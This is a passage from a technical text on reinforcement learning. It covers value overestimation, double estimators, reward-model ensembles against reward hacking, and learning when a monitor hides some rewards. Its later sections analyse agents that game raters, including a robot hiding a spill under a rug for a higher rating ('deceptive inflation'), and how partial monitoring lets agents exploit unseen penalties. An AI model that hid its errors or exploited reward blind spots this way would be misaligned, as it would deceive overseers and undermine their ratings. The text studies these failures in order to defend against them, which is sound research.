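Let Qᵢ be the estimate for action i in some state. It varies from one training run to another, and E[Qᵢ] is its average over runs. In every run, the largest estimate is at least as large as Qᵢ, so its average is at least E[Qᵢ]. This holds for every action, including the one with the highest average:

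E[ maxⱼ Qⱼ ] ≥ maxᵢ E[Qᵢ]

Apart from ties, the two sides are equal only if the same action comes out on top in every run.

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0 and their estimates have independent standard normal errors. Each estimate is right on average, but the expected maximum is 1.54. It would be 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with 100. If γ is 0.9, a target that uses the maximum of the ten estimates is too high by 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 on average, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states.

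The bias does not require independent errors. In their Double DQN paper, van Hasselt and colleagues consider m actions with the same true value and estimation errors that add up to zero. They prove that the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. With ten actions and C = 1, this bound is 0.33. The bound holds whether the errors come from noisy rewards, a poor fit by the network or a change in the environment.

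### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) keeps two tables, Qᴬ and Qᴮ, and updates one of them, chosen at random, after each transition. If it is Qᴬ's turn, the algorithm finds the action a* with the highest value in Qᴬ(s′, ·) and looks up that action's value in Qᴮ:

Qᴬ(s, a) ← Qᴬ(s, a) + η [ r + γ Qᴮ(s′, a*) − Qᴬ(s, a) ]

The update for Qᴮ swaps the roles of the two tables. In the ten-action example, the action with the highest estimate in Qᴬ has an average estimate of 1.54 in Qᴬ but 0 in Qᴮ, because Qᴮ's errors did not affect the choice.

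This removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is too low on average whenever Qᴬ might pick an inferior action. For example, if two actions have true values of 1 and 0 and each estimate has a standard normal error, Qᴬ picks the wrong action 24% of the time. The double estimate then averages 0.76 and the ordinary maximum averages 1.20, compared with a true maximum of 1. When all the actions are equally good, as in the ten-action example, the double estimate has no bias.

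Double DQN gets its second estimate from the target network. With w for the weights of the main network and θ for those of the target network, its target is:

r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w); θ)

This raised DQN's median score over 49 Atari games from 93.5% to 114.7%, where 100% is the score of a human player. But θ is an old copy of w, so the two networks share many of their errors. If the two errors for each action are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the bias in the ten-action example is 1.54ρ, which is 0.77 when ρ is 0.5 and 1.38 when ρ is 0.9. Immediately after each copy, the correlation is 1 and Double DQN is the same as ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the interval between copies in a tuned version partly for this reason.

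*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The paper's algorithm trains two Q-functions that share every network layer except the last, and each supplies the values for the other's targets. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47.

Nagarajan and colleagues then made the two Q-functions more independent, which reduced the bias but did not improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the bias fell so far that the agent often underestimated, and the gain in aggregate score over Double DQN shrank from 31% to 23%. Also giving each network its own replay memory lowered the estimates further and made the scores substantially worse, because each network had less data to learn from.

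### The minimum of two critics

Robots and other systems with continuous actions often use actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, outputs the action and another, the critic, estimates its value. The actor changes slowly, so the current and target critics are nearly the same, and Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that the Double DQN target did little to reduce overestimation there. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics towards the lower of two values:

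y = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, π(s′)), Q₂(s′, π(s′)) )

Here π(s′) is the actor's action, to which TD3 adds a little noise, and both values come from target networks. If the actor picks the action that critic 1 rates highest among the ten, and critic 2's errors are independent of critic 1's, the minimum averages −0.05, which is almost unbiased. With two equally good actions it averages −0.28. With only one action it averages −0.56, because there is no upward bias from selecting the highest estimate to offset the downward bias from taking the minimum.

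Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those estimates spread less. However, the agent may neglect a good action for a long time. When they removed the minimum from TD3, the average return over ten runs fell from 4,185 to 850 for a simulated four-legged robot, but rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, for a simulated running robot. They acknowledge that their critics are not fully independent, since both learn from the same replay memory and use each other's values in their targets.

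### When the error is in the reward

These methods assume that the errors in the two estimates are at least partly independent. A reward model's fixed error breaks this assumption because both estimates learn from the same wrong score.

Suppose the ten actions all lead back to the same state and all have a true reward of 0. The reward model's scores have standard normal errors, which stay the same once the model is trained. The action with the highest score then has an average error of 1.54. Van Hasselt proved that both tables in double Q-learning converge to the optimal Q-function for the reward they receive, so with γ = 0.9 they agree on:

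Qᴬ(a*) = Qᴮ(a*) = 1.54 / (1 − 0.9) = 15.4

The true value is 0. Randomly splitting the transitions between the tables does not remove the error, because both halves of the data contain it. Taking the minimum of the two estimates does not remove it either, because they are equal.

Suppose there is an eleventh action with a true reward of 1, which the model scores correctly. The agent chooses it only if all ten errors are below 1, which has a probability of 0.841¹⁰ = 0.18. With the other 82% of reward models, the agent settles on a worthless action and loses a true return of 10. The bound on this kind of loss, 2ε/(1 − γ), depends on the reward error but not on the estimator.

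If the scorer instead adds a new standard normal error at every step, the average of n scores has an error with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The highest of ten such averages is too high by 1.54/√n on average, or 0.15 after 100 scores each. Ordinary Q-learning therefore also reaches the right values eventually, but a double estimator reaches them sooner.

Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, and the option of leaving for a reward of zero. After 100,000 updates of every action, with a learning rate of 1/n at the nth update, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22. Double Q-learning converged much faster, without significant underestimation. Q-learning is slow here because, with a discount factor of 0.95, an overestimate shared by all the bets shrinks by a fraction of only 0.05/n per update.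 Even if no new noise pushes it up, halving it takes about a million times as many updates as the agent has already made.

Scoring the same output several times shows whether the scores contain random noise that averaging would reduce. A language model whose score changes each time has such noise, and may also have a fixed error. Averaging doesn't help with a reward model that always returns the same score, because its repeated scores contain no random noise.

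### Two reward models in place of one

The double estimator's logic also applies to the reward itself. Suppose the designer has two reward models, A and B, with independent errors. If the designer uses A to pick the best of the ten actions and B to score it, the score averages 0, which is correct.

One could train Qᴬ on A's scores and Qᴮ on B's, while keeping the crossed targets of double Q-learning. In the ten-action example, Qᴮ's value for the action that A scores highest is then 0 on average. The highest value in Qᴬ therefore averages 1.54 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.54 instead of 15.4, because only the error in the immediate reward remains.

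A more accurate value does not by itself lead to a better choice, though. If A still chooses the action, the agent takes a worthless one as often as before. To change the choice, the designer can combine the scores before the agent receives them, for example by taking their mean or their minimum. With the eleventh action included, the agent picks a worthless action with these probabilities:

| Reward | Worthless action chosen |
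| --- | --- |
| One model | 82% |
| Mean of two | 56% |
| Minimum of two | 23% |
| Mean of five | 12% |
| Minimum of five | 0.1% |

This example favors the minimum because every model scores the good action correctly. If the models were equally noisy on all actions, the mean would be better, since the mean of five scores has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the minimum has one of 0.67. The minimum is most useful when the models give similar scores to good, familiar outputs and widely varying scores to strange ones. A low quantile, such as the second lowest of ten scores, is a compromise that keeps one model's unusually low score from determining the result.

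Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common level, which training on comparisons does not ensure. Suppose model 1 scores two answers to a prompt at 5.0 and 4.0, and model 2 scores them at 0.1 and 0.6. The minimum comes from model 2 for both answers, so model 1's scores have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

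### The first ensemble experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A much larger reward model served as the true reward and labelled the training comparisons. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels to simulate disagreement between human raters. The five models trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

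The study compared scoring each answer by the ensemble's mean score, its minimum, and its mean minus λ times the variance. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final true score over a single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually made the true score fall as n grew, but the minimum and the variance penalty prevented this.

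With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its initial model, prevented the decline without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which significantly limited performance. However, because the experiment used another reward model as the ground truth, it could not detect errors that this model shared with the ensemble.

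Eisenstein and colleagues asked where the ensemble's diversity should come from, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

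When one reward model selected the answers, other reward models from the same pretraining run also rated them highly, while those from different runs rated them much lower. Reward models that share pretraining therefore share errors. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and both beat single models.

Coste and colleagues found that taking the minimum was one of the best rules, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The two studies used different data, models and training methods, so the results do not show which difference explains the disagreement.

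### Cheaper ensembles and a common formula

Scoring a response with an ensemble of five large reward models takes five times as much computation as scoring it with one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained one network with three output heads and reported true-reward performance similar to that of three full models. The heads share everything below the final layer, so they are likely to share more errors than separate networks would. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their final layers.

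Later work has mostly refined how the agent uses disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes reward uncertainty in policy training and estimates that uncertainty from an ensemble or by prompting a language model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when either the ensemble's members or the human annotators disagree.

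Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common rules from one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

The average is over the reward model's possible scores r for an output, and a smaller β makes r̃ more cautious. r̃ approaches the mean score as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used, with λ = 1/(2β).

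For a worthless answer, the rules give:

| Rule | Four models score 1, one scores −3 | All five score 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.08 | 1 |
| Formula with β = 1 | −1.46 | 1 |
| Minimum | −3 | 1 |

The cautious rules reject an answer if even one of the five models gives a different one, but when all five make the same mistake, every rule returns it unchanged.

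### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the reward models in each ensemble had several similar weaknesses, even when their pretraining differed, and that policies learned to exploit them. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

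The benefit of a larger ensemble depends on the correlation ρ between its members' errors. If each error has a variance of 1, the error in the mean of k scores has a standard deviation of √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). Averaging five independent models reduces the inflation in the ten-action example from 1.54 to 0.69. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it only to 1.19, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 1.09.

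Penalising disagreement doesn't remove the shared part of the error either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement gives information about errors specific to one judge, but none about an error common to all. The paper also cites work showing that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose each of three verifiers is wrong on half of the hardest answers, and any two of them err independently. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of those answers, or on none.

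More data of the same kind can make a shared error harder to notice. Five models trained on marks from the teacher who prefers long essays will all learn her preference, and training them on more of her marks will make them agree on it more closely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as a problem of decisions made under a misspecified model, which a better fit to the same observations may not fix. Retraining the reward models on the policy's latest outputs may not remove shared errors either. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots.

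### Choosing a remedy and measuring the error

For discrete actions, Double DQN is a sensible default because it needs no extra network. Two learned Q-functions can reduce the bias further, but in the experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues they increased training time by 11% with shared layers and 25% with separate networks. For continuous actions, the minimum of two critics is the usual choice, but the designer should check whether it makes the estimates too low. Training a language model on one score per complete answer, without bootstrapping, involves no maximum over next-state values, so a double estimator has nothing to correct. Training can still favor answers that exploit errors in the reward model, and an ensemble may help with those.

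An ensemble benefits more from varied pretraining, raters and types of evidence than from more random seeds. A designer with only two good reward models has to choose between combining them for training and holding one out as a check. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues held one out in 2022. They trained two reward models on separate sets of comparisons, used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it, and found that the scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both models came from the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the problem.

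To find out which error a run has, let Q be the average value estimate from a set of starting states, Ĝ the discounted proxy return that the agent then collects, and G the discounted true return from the same episodes. The total error splits into two parts:

Q − G = (Q − Ĝ) + (Ĝ − G)

Value overestimation is Q − Ĝ, and reward-model error is Ĝ − G. If Q is 18, Ĝ is 15 and G is 4, value overestimation accounts for 3 of the 14-point gap between Q and G, and reward-model error accounts for the other 11. A perfect double estimator would remove the overestimation but not the reward-model error.

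The first bracket can be measured with only the proxy reward. For instance, Fujimoto and colleagues compared the average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay memory. During the test, the agent should follow the policy whose values the network estimates, usually without exploration noise, and the reward model must stay fixed. The episodes must also be long enough that the missing return isn't mistaken for overestimation. With γ = 0.99 and a constant positive reward, stopping a continuing task after 100 steps leaves out 37% of the return.

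The designer can estimate the second bracket by having people rate a random sample of the episodes. If the reward model's scores are not on the same scale as the ratings, she can instead show raters pairs of answers, one from the initial policy and one from the trained policy. If the reward model scores the trained policy's answer 2.2 higher in each pair, raters should prefer it 90% of the time under the standard preference formula. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the reward model has overstated the improvement, even if the value estimates are accurate.

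## Learning when some rewards cannot be observed

People can rate only some of an agent's episodes, and training rewards often have similar gaps. For example, a household robot may receive rewards from its owner when she is home and from sensors in a few rooms. If it spills water while she is out, nobody penalizes it, but the spill is just as bad. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this with two linked decision processes, one for the task and one for the feedback.

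### The environment and the monitor

The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process with state sᴱ, action aᴱ and reward rᴱ, which is the true reward. The monitor, which decides whether the agent gets to see rᴱ, has its own state sᴹ, action aᴹ and reward rᴹ. Its state might be whether the owner is home, and its action might be to ask her for a mark, at a cost of 0.2. The monitor's next state can depend on the environment, so a robot may be able to switch on a sensor by walking up to it. After each step the agent receives rᴹ and an observed reward:

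r̂ ~ M(rᴱ, sᴹ, aᴹ)

The monitor function M returns a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved". The agent still aims to maximize the discounted sum of rᴱ + rᴹ, including every rᴱ it never sees. The monitor changes what the agent sees but not rᴱ itself, so what the agent learns about spilling water while the owner watches also applies when she is out. The model assumes the agent can see the monitor's state, and a later section covers the case where that state is hidden.

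A missing reward also differs from a sparse one, because ⊥ does not mean that the reward was zero. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states help with sparse rewards, but they cannot reveal the value of a hidden reward.

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the difference with three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B gives rewards of −10 and +2, and one between B and C gives −1 and +1. The agent sees a reward only if it asks, and there is no penalty for asking. If it treats an unobserved reward (⊥) as 0, it can count the −10 and the −1 as 0 by not asking on those steps. The trip between A and B then appears to give a total of 2, and the trip between B and C only 1. The agent therefore keeps travelling between A and B, for a true total reward of −8 per round trip.

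### Filling the gaps

An agent that receives ⊥ can treat it as 0, skip the update, or replace it with a reward model's prediction. In a small task, the reward model can be a table of the average observed reward for each state and action.

Suppose action A always has a true reward of 1, but the agent sees it only half the time. Action B has a reward of 0.6, which the agent always sees. If the agent treats missing rewards as 0, A averages 0.5, so the agent prefers B and gets 0.4 less reward per step. Skipping the update when the reward is missing, or filling it in with a reward model, gives A its correct value of 1.

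Now suppose A succeeds half the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise gets 0. The monitor shows 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, perhaps because happy customers leave more ratings. In 100 attempts, the agent sees 45 successes and 15 failures, which average 45/60 = 0.75, although the true average is 0.5. An agent that averages only the rewards it sees therefore wrongly prefers A to B. A reward model fitted to the visible rewards makes the same mistake.

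| Method | Reward of 1, seen half the time | Successes seen 90%, failures 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat missing as 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Skip the update | 1 | 0.75 |
| Reward model | 1 | 0.75 |
| Truth | 1 | 0.5 |

Zero-filling comes closest in the last column only because most of the hidden rewards happen to be zeros.

If the designer knows how often successes and failures are each visible, she can correct the average by counting each visible success as 1/0.9 successes and each visible failure as 1/0.3 failures, which restores 50 of each. But she cannot work out these rates from the ratings alone. If A succeeded 75% of the time and the monitor showed 60% of all results, the agent would again see 45 successes, 15 failures and 40 gaps. The designer can tell the two cases apart by checking the outcomes of a random sample of the gaps, because 5 of the 40 hidden attempts were successes in the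 first case and 30 were in the second.

Skipping and predicting give the same answer in a single choice like this, but they differ over many steps because an agent that skips an update also discards the monitoring penalty and the information about where its action led. Parisi and colleagues compared the methods on a grid of nine squares with a reward of 1 at the goal and, in two of the three versions, squares with a penalty of 10. In two versions, the agent lost 0.2 each time it asked to see a reward. In the third, a button in the grid switched monitoring on and off, and the agent lost 0.2 for every step with monitoring on.

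The agent that treated ⊥ as 0 asked only on the step into the goal, where asking raised the reward it counted from 0 to 0.8. It walked over penalty squares unmonitored, as if they were harmless. The agent that skipped updates when the reward was ⊥ asked on every step, because its initial values for unmonitored moves never changed. In the button version, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off. The agent with a reward model found the best policy in all three versions. Each method settled on the same behaviour in all 100 runs.

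Parisi and colleagues also tried learning separate Q-functions for the task reward and the monitoring cost. This worked when the agent could ask to see the reward, but failed when it had to use the button. In one square, the task values were highest for the safe route and the monitoring values were highest for a quick exit across the penalty squares, but their sum was highest for walking into a wall. When the agent instead gave the task values priority, it never stopped to switch the monitor off.

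### What the convergence proof covers

Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a reward table converges to an optimal policy under three assumptions about the monitored process:

- The agent can reach every combination of environment state and monitor state from every other.
- For every environment state and action, the agent will see the reward in at least some circumstances if it explores forever.
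- The monitor is truthful, so it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

The usual conditions for tabular Q-learning must also hold, and the agent's behaviour must approach the greedy policy while it keeps exploring. The agent then sees a reward for every environment state and action infinitely often, so each average in the table converges to the true mean, and the ordinary Q-learning proof applies. The reward table is not indexed by the monitor's state, so the agent can use a reward it saw with monitoring on to value the same action with monitoring off.

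The first example, with a reward of 1 that is visible half the time, meets these conditions, and the reward table converges to 1. The 90% and 30% example also meets all three assumptions, because the agent keeps seeing both results and every reward it sees is accurate. But the average converges to 0.75, so the proof's step from "seen infinitely often" to "correct on average" fails. No other algorithm could fix this, because the same observations could come from a success rate of 75%, for which A really is better than B.

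The proof therefore also requires that, for a given state and action, either the reward never varies or its visibility does not depend on its size. The grid rewards were fixed or slightly noisy, and their visibility depended only on the monitor, so the problem could not arise there. It may arise when a designer collects voluntary ratings.

A truthful monitor also cannot clip rewards. If the monitor in the three-place example clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, both round trips would appear to earn 0. A monitor that reports wrong rewards is a case of the corrupt reward model described earlier.

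### Why optimistic exploration fails

The proof assumes that the agent explores enough but doesn't specify how. A common strategy is optimism, in which the agent starts with high value estimates and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than estimated, the agent lowers its estimate and tries something else, so this strategy works only if the agent can observe the reward.

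Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate the problem with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin and can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can learn this only by pushing it during training.

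Suppose the corridor has six squares, the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, an episode ends when the agent takes a coin, and γ is 0.9. The left coin is one step away and the right coin is four, so their true values from the start are 0.1 and 0.9³ = 0.73. An optimistic agent initially assumes that each coin is worth 1. It therefore values going left at 1 and going right at 0.73, and pushing the button first would lower either value. The agent goes left and receives ⊥, so its estimate stays at 1 and it goes left in every later episode. Filling in the missing reward with a reward model doesn't help, because the model has no observed coin rewards to train on.

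Posterior sampling fails in the same way. The agent picks one plausible version of the environment at random and acts optimally in it. Pushing the button is a waste in every plausible version, so the agent never pushes it.

Parisi and colleagues avoid the problem by exploring without reference to rewards. Their algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, where the state includes the monitor's. At step t, it finds the least-tried pair g, with count Nₜ(g), and computes:

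βₜ = log t / Nₜ(g)

If βₜ is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for that pair. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With a threshold of 1, every pair needs about 9 visits by step 10,000 and about 14 by step 1,000,000. The required number of visits keeps growing, but so slowly that the share of time the agent spends exploring shrinks toward zero.

The agent learns to reach a chosen pair by using a separate value function, with a reward of 1 for reaching that pair and 0 otherwise. The agent can always observe this reward, whatever the monitor does. In the corridor, pushing the button eventually becomes the least-tried action, so the agent pushes it.

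If the agent needs at most D steps on average to reach any pair from any state, the expected share of its time spent exploring up to step t is less than:

(number of pairs × D / t) × (log t / threshold + 1)

With 100 pairs, D = 50 and a threshold of 1, the formula gives about 7% after a million steps. After 10,000 steps it gives more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. In the limit, the agent tries everything infinitely often and acts greedily almost all the time. Its behaviour then converges to the optimal policy, given the three assumptions about the monitor and the extra condition on visibility.

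In the experiments, every method used a reward model to estimate the rewards it could not observe, so the methods differed only in how they explored. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of 100 runs in every environment and with every monitor. Optimism was fastest when rewards were always visible and the environment was deterministic, but it often failed even with a monitor that hid non-zero rewards at random half the time.

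All of these environments were small enough to store the values in tables. The method needs one value function per pair, so 1,000 pairs require a million entries. It also spends effort on every pair, including those that are irrelevant to the task.

### Rewards that the agent can never see

If some rewards are never visible, the second assumption fails, and no amount of exploration will reveal them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three doors. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see what is behind the third. The paper defines the best policy as the one that does best if every reward that can never be seen takes its lowest possible value. The agent should therefore choose the gold, even if the third door really leads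 to the treasure.

The algorithm learns a model of the environment and the monitor, and plans with it. If it has observed the reward for a state-action pair, it uses the average observed reward plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of observations. Otherwise, it uses the lowest possible reward. On its own, this pessimism would stop the agent from ever trying to observe those rewards, so the algorithm alternates between "optimise" episodes, in which it plans with the pessimistic rewards, and "observe" episodes, in which it plans to reveal rewards it has never observed.

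The observe episodes need a rule for when to give up. If the agent has tried a pair n times and seen ⊥ every time, the algorithm assigns it this upper estimate of the chance of seeing the reward:

1 − exp(−c/n)

With c = 3, the estimate is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after 100. The agent therefore tries less and less to observe rewards that stay hidden, but doesn't rule any of them out after a few attempts.

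Kazemipour and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy is within ε of the best worst-case value at all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithms, that number grows in proportion to:

|S| |A| H / ( ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum episode length, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time instead of always makes the bound 20 times larger, and halving ε makes it eight times larger. The paper shows that no algorithm can avoid the factor of 1/ρ in a simpler setting with a single state. The guarantee also gives a lower bound on the true return, because the hidden rewards cannot be worse than the agent assumes.

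The designer has to know the lowest possible reward, and any reward the monitor shows has to be the true one. The algorithm averages only visible rewards, so its estimates would also be wrong in the 90% and 30% example.

On 48 benchmark tasks from the earlier exploration study, the new algorithm outperformed that study's method on 43 and roughly matched it on the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues tuned the new algorithm's settings by hand for each environment. In a further task, some squares had a hidden reward of −10. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The older method kept visiting them because its reward table started with random values that no observation corrected. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that starting the table at the lowest possible reward would eventually fix this. Giving the new algorithm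 a correct description of the 5% monitor in advance cut the steps it needed by about 30%.

The algorithm assumes that hidden squares have the worst possible reward, and in this test they did. If they had been harmless and on the shortest route, the agent would still have detoured around them in every episode.

### Generalising from monitored to unmonitored states

If a reward is never visible, an agent that stores rewards in a table can only guess its value or assume the worst, but a neural network can generalise from similar states where the reward is visible. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot moves on a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants and earns 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. A table for this task would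 need to cover more than 10¹⁸ states. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a DQN together with a second network that learns to predict rewards from the visible ones alone.

When the robot could ask to see a reward for a penalty of 0.2, the results resembled those on the small grid. The agent with a reward model watered the plants and soon stopped asking. The agent that treated ⊥ as 0 asked all the time, and the one that skipped updates asked whenever it watered.

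In the next test, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. Formally, no agent can learn to solve this task, because everything it observes is consistent with a world in which plants on the right should stay dry. The reward model still predicted that those plants needed water, and the robot earned almost as much on the right as on the left. A robot using a pessimistic table would have assumed the worst about every action on the right, stayed on the left, and let half of the plants dry out.

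Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one carries a penalty of 1. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the ordinary plants. The network's input marked a cactus differently from a plant, but no visible reward had ever depended on that difference. The same generalisation succeeded with the plants and failed with the cacti, and the agent had no observation that could show whether it was right. Mohammedalamen and Bowling write in the journal version, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2026), that success depends on how the input represents the state, how the network generalises and how regular the rewards are. The designer controls only the first two.

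The remedy trains an ensemble of 500 reward models on the monitored half, each from different random starting weights. The algorithm repeatedly draws ten of them and improves the policy on the average of the worst five or, for more caution, on the single worst. This time the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the other half contained unfamiliar plants as well.

With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type 4.0 times per episode (95% interval 0.8 to 8.0), about as often as it watered ordinary plants. The input code for this type was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, which may explain why the robot watered it so often. The most cautious policy watered this type about a fifth as often, and it watered ordinary plants in the unmonitored half 16% more often than before.

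Like the ensembles in the previous section, the cautious policy depends on disagreement between the models. Here every model was trained on examples that included plants that should not be watered, so their predictions for a new plant could differ. If all 500 had been trained only on ordinary plants, they might all have predicted that a cactus needs watering, and using the worst of ten predictions would have been no more cautious than using the average. The experiment also measured how often the robot watered the unfamiliar plants, which shows how cautious it was but not whether it was right to be cautious.

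### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far, the monitor has either shown the true reward or shown nothing. A person who sees only part of what the agent did usually gives a rating anyway, and has to guess about the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse training on such ratings. Write τ for everything that happened in an episode, o(τ) for the part the rater sees, and B for her beliefs about what could have produced it. If the designer treats her judgements as if she had seen everything, the agent trains on this return:

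Ĝ(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | o(τ)) G(τ′)

The sum is over every episode τ′ that she thinks possible, and G is the true return. Each episode gets the average true return of the episodes she thinks it might have been.

Suppose a robot has mopped a kitchen. A clean floor is worth 1, a visible spill 0 and a spill hidden under the rug −1. When the floor looks clean, the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the rug hides a spill, so her rating is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A robot that has spilled water therefore gets a rating of 0 for leaving the spill in view and 0.8 for hiding it. Lang and colleagues call hiding the spill for a higher rating "deceptive inflation".

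Because the owner is uncertain, she also underrates honest work, giving a clean floor 0.8 instead of 1. If the robot can film its work, filming removes her doubt but lowers the true return from 1 to 0.9. She rates the filmed work 0.9, so the robot learns to film every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened, a policy that is optimal for Ĝ but not for G must show at least one of the two faults, compared with a policy that is optimal for G.

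The rating error is systematic because it depends on what the agent did. It is 1.8 for a hidden spill and −0.2 for a clean floor. Neither relabelling nor adding raters who see and believe the same things would remove it.

Sometimes the designer can work backwards to the true return. This requires knowing what the rater saw and what she believed. Let x be the value of a clean floor and z the value of a hidden spill. The rating of a clean-looking floor gives one equation:

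0.9x + 0.1z = 0.8

The values x = 1 and z = −1 fit, but so do x = 0.8 and z = 0.8, so this rating alone cannot show that hiding a spill is bad. Now suppose the rug is sometimes lumpy. The owner then puts the chance of a hidden spill at 50%, and her rating is 0, which gives a second equation:

0.5x + 0.5z = 0

Together, the equations have only one solution, x = 1 and z = −1. The designer has to assume that the lump has no value, so that x and z mean the same thing in both cases. Lang and colleagues prove a general version for comparisons between episodes. The comparisons determine the true return, up to a constant, unless another reward function changes the returns in a way that averages out under each of the rater's beliefs. They also describe realistic cases in which this ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback the designer collects.

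Even a unique solution can be sensitive to small errors. If the owner had put the chance of a hidden spill at 20% for the lumpy rug, her two ratings would have been 0.8 and 0.6. The difference between x and z would then be (0.8 − 0.6)/0.1 = 2, and an error of 0.05 in one rating would change it by 0.5. An error in the designer's model of her beliefs can have a similar effect. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) require only a belief model flexible enough to cover the true one, rather than an exact model, and propose using foundation models to build it.

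Alternatively, the designer can have someone lift the rug in a random sample of kitchens after the robot has finished. If she inspects a share p of the kitchens and keeps the ratings from the uninspected ones in the training data, hiding a spill earns 0.8 − 1.8p on average. Hiding the spill therefore beats leaving it in view until she inspects more than 44% of the kitchens. If she treats the rating of every uninspected kitchen as ⊥ and fills it in with a reward model that learns what was under the rug, hiding a spill gets its true value of −1 at any inspection rate. Inspecting 5% of the kitchens gives her only a twentieth as many ratings to learn from, but because she chose the kitchens at random, whether a rating is visible does not depend on how well the robot cleaned.

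## Rewards that change while the agent is learning

An owner who inspects a random sample of kitchens learns more each week about what her robot hides, and she can retrain its reward model on what she finds. Each new reward model should be closer to the true reward, but the agent has learned its value estimates and policy from the old ones.

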